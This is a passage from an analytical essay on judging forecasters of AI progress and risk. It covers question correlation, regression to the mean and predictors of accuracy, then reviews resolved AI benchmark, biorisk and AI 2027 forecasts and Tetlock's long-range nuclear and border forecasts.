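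Organisers can learn more from the same number of questions by varying the subject. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions about benchmarks are only as informative as 9 independent questions. Divided equally among five unrelated subjects, with the same correlation within each, a hundred questions would be as informative as about 34. Spreading the questions over several years should also help, because the pace of progress varies from year to year, but a company that must decide in three weeks can't do this.

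### Records without a single event

Separating skill from luck in forecasts of rare harms takes a very long record, even when the questions are independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each harm in a series a 0.4% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. Each harm that does not occur favours the first forecaster by a Bayes factor of $0.996/0.97\approx 1.027$, so it takes 114 independent non-events in a row to favour the first by 20 to 1. A single event favours the second by $0.03/0.004=7.5$ to 1, which cancels about 76 non-events.

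If each forecast is about a harm that might follow one model's release, and a company releases six models a year, 114 non-events would take 19 years. Even if the 0.4% forecaster is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 114 harms occurs and breaks the streak.

Independence matters even more here than it does for benchmark questions. Suppose the second forecaster gives each harm a 3% chance because they see a 10% chance that current safeguards are useless, in which case each harm has a 30% chance, and a 90% chance that the safeguards work perfectly. This forecaster gives at least a 90% chance to a record with no harms, however long it becomes, so such a record could favour the other forecaster by no more than $1/0.9$, or 1.11 to 1.

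The same years without an incident may therefore count much more against one forecaster than another, even if both say 3%. A company that hopes to learn from those years should also ask its forecasters for the probability that no incident occurs in the whole period. Without that number, it cannot work out how much the lack of incidents counts against any of them.

### The best of many

A company choosing from a large pool has another difficulty, since it will naturally look at whoever came first. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, asks whether the winner of a prediction tournament is the best forecaster or a lucky one. He won the first football tournament held by his own mathematics department, in 2010, with rough estimates, and did much worse once his colleagues began to use official data on the teams. (In his case the competition improved, which is a second reason not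 to expect winners to repeat.)

Luck alone can produce an impressive winner. If 100 forecasters were equally skilled and their scores differed only by independent luck, the best of them would on average finish about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. We should expect that person to get an average score in the next tournament. When skill varies too, the winner is usually both more skilled and luckier than most, so their next score will tend to be closer to the mean but still above it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

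How far top scorers fall back toward the average depends on how strongly scores in one period correlate with scores in the next. Atanasov and colleagues followed participants in the Good Judgment Project across seasons of about nine months. Among people who gave probabilities directly, the correlation between rankings in successive seasons was 0.37 for 412 forecasters and 0.44 for 244. Among people who traded in prediction markets, it was 0.25 and 0.18, probably because one large bet can sharply raise or lower a trader's ranking.

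If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of 0.4 between seasons, we should expect the same people to average about one standard deviation above it the next season. They would still beat roughly five in six of the others but would no longer look extraordinary. This estimate may be somewhat low, because the correlations exclude everyone promoted to superforecaster, and removing the extremes of a group usually lowers a correlation.

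The superforecasters' later record shows that plenty of skill remained. In the fourth season, the average Brier score in their market of 122 traders was 20% lower than in the other participants' market of 404. In a parallel comparison of people working in teams, the superforecasters' advantage was 23%. Teamwork can't fully explain these results, because the traders worked separately, but workshop invitations and pride in the title may have helped. Superforecasters who had already spent a season in the group did better than most of the newly promoted. The veterans had a longer record but also more practice, so the comparison can't separate selection from learning.

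The discount for luck should be larger for a single hire than for a group of 122 people, because luck partly averages out across the group. The same caution applies when developers enter many versions of an AI system on a leaderboard such as ForecastBench and publicise the best result. A simple safeguard is to choose the forecaster using one set of questions and estimate their accuracy using another.

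### What predicts a forecaster's accuracy

Qualifications, test results and working habits correlate only weakly with forecasters' accuracy, so they may not help a company much when past scores are this noisy. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 published correlations between accuracy and such measures. Among the measures that did not themselves use accuracy, the median strength was 0.20.

Because those studies had used different questions and different people, Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared the measures on a single dataset. They took 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project who had worked alone and had made at least two forecasts on at least ten questions. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, then tested how well measures from one half predicted Brier scores on the other. Test results and biographical facts don't depend on the split, so they compared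 these with accuracy directly. They adjusted the scores for difficulty.

| What is known about the forecaster | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brier score on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness of first forecasts to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Making small changes when updating | 0.45 |
| Updating often | 0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
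| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is clearly the best guide to forecasting skill. When accuracy on dozens of questions was available, a statistical model that kept only useful predictors dropped reasoning tests, knowledge tests, education and self-rated expertise. It kept some measures of how people forecast, such as how confident their first forecasts were and how close those forecasts came to the crowd's.

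Ranking 515 people of very different ability is easier than separating two good ones, which helps explain how the correlation reached 0.74 with only about 21 questions per half on average. The random halves also came from the same period, so anyone following the news closely then would do well on both. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the correlation between seasons at about 0.45, which is the better guide for a company that has to use old scores to choose a forecaster for a new decision.

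Some of the consistency in forecasters' scores reflects effort. Scores on people's last forecasts before a question resolved were more consistent (0.83) than scores on their first (0.68), perhaps because some people reliably update their forecasts and others don't. This diligence helps in a tournament lasting months, but it may matter less when a company needs a single forecast within days.

The American intelligence research agency IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2018 and 2019. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, forecasters' accuracy on separate sets of questions correlated at 0.36 among 326 volunteers in the first season, and at 0.54 among 547 paid online workers in the second. Among the volunteers, measures of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy. Once 20 questions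 had resolved, a person's forecasting record predicted accuracy better than these traits did, although until about 40 had resolved, the most useful part of the record was the number of forecasts the person had made. With 80 resolved, a model combining all this information explained 57% of the differences on the remaining questions when scores were adjusted for each question's difficulty and for how early people forecast. With plain standardised scores, it explained 34%.

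A company starting a new panel could therefore screen forecasters with reasoning tests at first, then use their scores instead after a few dozen questions. It should give little weight to confidence or reputation. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review includes an older finding that political experts who were more in demand as advisers and commentators tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Doctors working on a clinical trial predicted its result no better than outside observers.

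The Good Judgment Project required all its forecasters to have at least a bachelor's degree, so the near-zero figure for advanced degrees comes from comparing graduates with people who had further degrees, mostly on questions outside their own fields. A company can't infer from it whether a virologist would forecast better than a well-read amateur on how much a model helps someone grow a virus. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe the evidence outside geopolitics and economics as thin.

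## What the resolved forecasts about AI show

Most of the evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitics, but enough questions about AI have now resolved to check how well people forecast AI. Panels of experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests. People who follow AI closely were more accurate, and progress was slower than one well-known scenario predicted. The direction of the error also depended on what was being forecast. In biology, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory.

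### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, has the longest record. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers forecast and debate questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

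Four of these questions were about tests of AI. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth question was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

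| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios gives a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts, but only if the four questions were independent. All four outcomes resulted from rapid progress in language models, and counting them as a single surprise gives a factor of only about 3. The experts also thought the outcomes unlikely, giving them an average probability of one in four.

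Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This is partly because experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

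In both fields, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have done better on AI because they knew more about it, or because specialists tend to expect their own field to move quickly, and we can't tell which from four related outcomes.

Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose further than either group expected, so its good average across the tournament is little reason to use it for a new model's capabilities. Trend extrapolation is a more serious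 rival. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved on a typical individual by about one standard deviation, which was enough to give weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but no evidence of beating the trend. (The participants did know more than most people. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.)

The organisers had hoped that the resolved questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. They compared people's accuracy on those questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had changed the other group's views much.

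The next batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Shorter horizons and fresher information

Forecasters in 2022 had to look almost three years ahead, to a kind of AI product that hardly anyone had used. A survey by AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, gave forecasters the easier task of predicting, about a year ahead, where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

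Most of the 421 respondents came through the newsletter and AI Digest's posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction above 10%.

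| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

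These are good forecasts, considering how far the scores moved in a year. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI infers from respondents' written reasons that some had not extrapolated the existing trend. The best published score also depends partly on what companies choose to publish, and Epoch AI infers that other respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny.

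The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. About a third of respondents answered before the announcement, and their median was around 30% below the eventual FrontierMath result. The median among later respondents was around 10% too high. If the organisers had closed the survey before the announcement, the same population would have looked far too cautious.

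Errors of a few points on these benchmarks mean little, because the measurements shifted. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. For FrontierMath, the 24% came from OpenAI's testing and the final 40.7% from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's testing tends to produce lower scores, and its best figure for o3 was 18.7%.

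Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, and the average across all seven numerical questions was about 77%. That is close to calibrated, but people answering the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the roughly 900 ranges amount to evidence from only seven questions.

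Coverage was worst on revenue, at 58%. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total reached $30.4 billion. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the miss. Even from the true total of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, the twofold to threefold annual growth that many respondents assumed would give at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

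The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, but 0.625% did. So a group that forecast benchmark results well made larger errors on the consequences of AI, overestimating some and underestimating others.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher short-run benchmark forecasts than the others, but they scored about the same. The small difference in scores favoured respondents with longer timelines (p = 0.39).

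The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discloses that Eli Lifland, a project member, resolved the questions and chose the scoring method. He kept his own entry anonymous for that reason, but colleagues of his finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Most questions depended on published numbers, which left little room for favouritism. Anyone who runs a similar survey to choose forecasters should still have an outsider do the judging.

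The Forecasting Research Institute has meanwhile been running a larger and more conventional panel, a monthly survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel, known as LEAP, has more than 300 experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it will continue through 2028. Most of its questions are still open, but two already have partial results.

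In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing.

A reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the forecast missed by only three problems, and when a question is about the best score of any model, any of several models could score high by luck.

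The second result concerns METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with an 80% success rate, rather than 50%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best model could then manage tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the public's forecast was already too low with more than seven months to go. If the length kept doubling every seven months, the long-run pace of METR's 50% measure, it would pass six hours by the end of December.

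### Biological risk, on paper and at the bench

Benchmark scores matter to a release decision mainly because of what they imply about harm, and for biology researchers have collected forecasts of both.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. One question was when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

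The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of the forecasters surveyed thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. It scored 43.8% on the full test. Those forecasters were wrong by at least five years about something that was almost true when they answered, which suggests that many of them did not know what current models could do.

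The experts had also estimated how much such a result would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put that risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Combined with the test result, those estimates imply that the risk had already risen fivefold. But the experts gave the higher figure for an achievement they thought was years away, and some may have pictured a system far more capable overall than o3. If AI reaches a threshold much earlier than expected, it could mean that the danger is greater or that the threshold was a poor measure of it.

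The AI Digest survey also covered biological risk. OpenAI's safety framework at the time rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, both from low to medium, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Respondents gave the fourth area, persuasion, a 40% chance of rising, but OpenAI removed it from the framework in April 2025, which voided the question.

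These questions resolved on OpenAI's own ratings, so forecasters had to predict how the company would judge its models as well as what the models could do. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents expected OpenAI to hold its biology rating down, but it mainly attributes the forecasts to doubt that language models would meaningfully help people with only basic training. Epoch AI believes GPT-5.2 can give such help.

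Forecasters made the opposite error when predicting the results of an experiment with people. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

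| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages imply about five successes in the first group and four in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the models, but they are evidence against the forecasts. If the true success rate with models had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been well under 1%.

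Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest away, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, and the ranking depends on the measure. The uplift ratio is the forecast success rate with a language model divided by the rate without one. Virologists expected a ratio of 1.3 and superforecasters expected 2, while the actual ratio was 0.8. The virologists badly overestimated how often novices would succeed, with or without a model, but were closer than the superforecasters on how much the model would add.

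After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents also predicted that if Active Site repeated the trial with newer language models, 7% of novices using them would complete the tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

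The virology test and the trial do not contradict each other, because the test is a written exam for models, while the trial depended on beginners handling cells and DNA. Finding a fault on paper is only one of the skills those beginners needed. Both involved models from around the middle of 2025, so the newer models that prompted Epoch AI's judgement might help novices more. Still, a company cannot correct every forecast about biology in the same direction, because people who underestimate a model's test scores may still overestimate what a novice can do with it.

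### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might advance from unreliable assistants to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each numerical result as a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

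The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for a leading company. Its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The writers thought most of their descriptive predictions were on pace, including the one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but struggle to find widespread use. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now put the lead at zero to two months.

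How far the scenario ran ahead depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 0.65 is an average over categories of prediction. The average over individual predictions is 0.75, and their median is 0.84. Both are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The writers say they preferred to average over categories so that computing power would not dominate, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

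Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the writers' model and 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The scenario scored poorly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the writers had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. In the meantime, METR had run a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) suggests that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

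None of this yields a Brier or log score, because the scenario gives one path without probabilities. Someone who gave that path a 10% chance of being right could have written the same text as someone who gave it 60%. Some of its claims also can't be graded yet. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that the claims about revenue and benchmarks are graded carefully, while those about whether models share human aims can't be tested until something goes badly wrong.

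The grading changed the writers' forecasts. They had originally forecast that AI would advance from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the original pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

On METR's 80% measure, a projection at the scenario's speed reaches tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The median expert on the LEAP panel expected 3.4 hours. The two forecasts differed by a factor of about 35 for a date only months away. The best model stood at 3.1 hours in May, and the measure would have to double more than five times in under eight months to reach 120 hours. The result will very probably fall between the two forecasts.

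Other public predictions share AI 2027's weakness of not giving probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% hit rate would be excellent for forecasts of unlikely events and poor for forecasts of near-certain ones, and we cannot tell from the count which kind these were. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it marks three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four as open or too early to judge. Calling a prediction on track is itself a forecast, so only one of the eight has been settled.

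### Recruitment, trends and the period

Each group's forecasts roughly match how its members came to forecast AI. The superforecasters in the XPT, who had earned their title mostly on geopolitics, were the most cautious in forecasting AI, and the experts were somewhat less cautious. Readers of an AI newsletter were close on benchmarks. AI 2027, a scenario built around rapid progress, was too fast on most of its numbers. A company could probably get a reassuring or an alarming forecast by choosing its panel accordingly, even if every panelist answered honestly.

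That ordering is suggestive at best, since these groups answered different questions in different years. The newsletter readers forecast only one year ahead, and most of them could already see o3's results. The XPT's participants would surely have done better with the same advantages. Comparisons between people who answered the same questions show a weaker pattern. Experts beat superforecasters on AI in the XPT, superforecasters did at least as well as experts on the laboratory trial, and timelines made no clear difference in the AI Digest survey.

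A group's bias can also change over time. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale since the previous summer, about twice as much as the experts had. Anyone who now raises every superforecaster's estimate because of the XPT risks correcting for an error that the superforecasters may already have noticed.

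Trend extrapolation did well in the XPT, and since then it seems to have been about right on when AI would overtake the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero.

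But an extrapolation is only as good as the series it extends. The AI Digest respondents who assumed that revenue would double or triple were extrapolating too. A comment on the AI 2027 grading quotes Alexander's review of an older model of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came close on spending and the price of computing power but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The actual rate was about 200%. She had taken her figure mainly from a paper on an image-recognition task, where most of the easy gains had already happened. (Cotra later came third in the AI Digest survey.)

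Nearly all of these questions also resolved during a single period of rapid AI progress, from 2023 to 2026, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent questions would. A forecaster who always expects fast progress would have a good record on the AI questions in both the XPT and LEAP, whether or not they understood why progress was fast, and these results don't show how that forecaster would do if progress slowed. The questions that bear most directly on release decisions have barely begun to resolve. LEAP asked its panel some of them only in 2026, in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They include how likely AI is to cause a serious harm and when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

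## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long-term risk

Until more questions about serious harm resolve, a company can judge the people who forecast such harm only by how they did on other questions, most of them shorter and more ordinary. The tournament winner who gave a biological attack a 0.1% chance, for instance, has a good record on elections and wars. To treat that record as a reason to believe the 0.1%, the company has to accept four premises:

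- The record reflects skill and not just luck.
- The skill is stable, so the forecaster still has it.
- The new question calls on the same skill.
- Conditions have not changed in a way that makes the skill useless.

Modest doubts about each premise add up. A company that was 80% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true, would be only 41% sure that all four are true.

### Skill that lasts

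*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are a small minority of a self-selected group and are defined by their results. Luck could explain one season's results, but the superforecasters stayed ahead in later seasons. Past accuracy is therefore good evidence of skill for superforecasters as a group, but weaker evidence for one person with a few dozen resolved questions.

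A forecaster needs skill only on the day of the forecast, so a five-year question requires a recent record rather than five years of steady skill. The correlation of about 0.45 between seasons of the Good Judgment Project means that a score from last year deserves some weight and a score from a decade ago probably deserves much less.

### The same skill on a longer question

The premise that a new question requires the same skill is harder to defend. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* argues that tidy tournament questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a benchmark by a given date, but poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. Tournament forecasters also get news and feedback within months, while nobody has yet had feedback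 on a forecast for 2100.

Careful question-writing answers part of this objection, since a question about a biological attack can specify a death toll, a deadline and who will judge the outcome. The long horizon is still a concern, though a little evidence favours the forecasters. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, describes unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project on how accuracy changed with the time left before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at putting the right answer above 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Open Philanthropy considers this compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer horizons.

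Accuracy over 375 days may not carry over to forecasts of risk by 2100, a period about seventy times as long. Checking whether a forecast was on the right side of 50% is also a poor test for rare harms, because it can't distinguish a specialist who says 3% from a tournament winner who says 0.1%.

### Old forecasts that nobody can grade

Open Philanthropy tried to learn more by grading old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. It reviewed earlier studies and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much of value from them.

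Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how reliable they had to be. Others that year expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it's unclear whether a program that only passed IQ tests would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much better, because anyone can look up the answer. Even precise forecasts can be hard to score, though. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be aged 14 or older in 2000, the commissioned study found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted people from the age of 15.

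Most of the old forecasts also lacked probabilities, so the number that came true is as poor a measure of skill as the State of AI Report's hit rate.

A missing baseline is just as serious a problem. Anyone could correctly predict that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To judge how hard the questions were, a grader needs to know how well a simple method would have done on them, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time. For forecasts made in 1964, a grader can sometimes reconstruct the trend but can no longer run the poll.

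One way to fix a vague question is to name a judge in advance and have forecasters predict the judge's verdict. For example, one XPT question is about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The question will have a clear answer, but forecasters must predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the progress of AI.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

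One small study avoids most of these problems. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, collected long-range forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and from 34 in 1997, alongside a larger study of political experts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022.

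In each year, participants considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. They gave the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points.

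In 1988, Tetlock counted people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their career. In 1997, he counted them if they said they had written about it. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine specialists on borders. The generalists were the other participants, who were highly educated and mostly professionals in related fields. The table gives average Brier scores.

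| Subject | Horizon | Always predicting no change | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The specialists were clearly better than the generalists at predicting which countries would test nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the generalists. On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage at any time horizon.

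*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measures discrimination as the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random event that happened than to a random one that didn't. For proliferation specialists, this fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25. For generalists it fell from 0.93 to 0.89, and on borders it fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both groups. So accuracy doesn't necessarily collapse after five years, although some sceptics had claimed it must.

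These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The reply to commentators also reports that a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of cases, with false alarms on 4% of the rest. But Pakistan was the only country to test within five years of a forecast, and eleven specialists had given forecasts for it, so the 82% appears to mean that nine of those eleven gave Pakistan at least 30%. The statistical test behind the specialists' advantage (p < 0.001) treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as independent, although the same countries appear repeatedly.

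Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters "a fighting chance", and they concede that a sceptic could attribute the result to easy questions in a calm period. They reply that the specialists still beat the generalists when the scoring covered only the harder cases, for example the three countries that tested nuclear weapons plus Iran, or those four plus Iraq, Syria and Libya. Scoring only the three countries that tested would prove little, since it rewards anyone who gives high probabilities. But the specialists also gave lower probabilities than the generalists to most of the countries that never tested, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%), although they were further off on Iran (52% against 46%).

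Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that knowledge helped with weapons and not with borders because the causes of weapons programs are more regular. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can list them and check who has them. Borders change for too many different reasons for a specialist to do the same. Expertise should help most where causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that generalists know them too.

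These results partly support the idea that skill carries over from short questions to long ones. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly with time on the subject where specialists had an advantage. However, the horizons overlap, so Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year scores of everyone who had forecast them in 1997. The skill also stayed within one subject, so the study doesn't show that somebody who is good at forecasting elections will be good at forecasting nuclear weapons. A company makes a similar assumption when it asks a tournament winner about biological attacks.

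### When conditions change

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% within 10 years, 11% within 25 and 40% within 100. The generalists averaged 13%, 18% and 42%.

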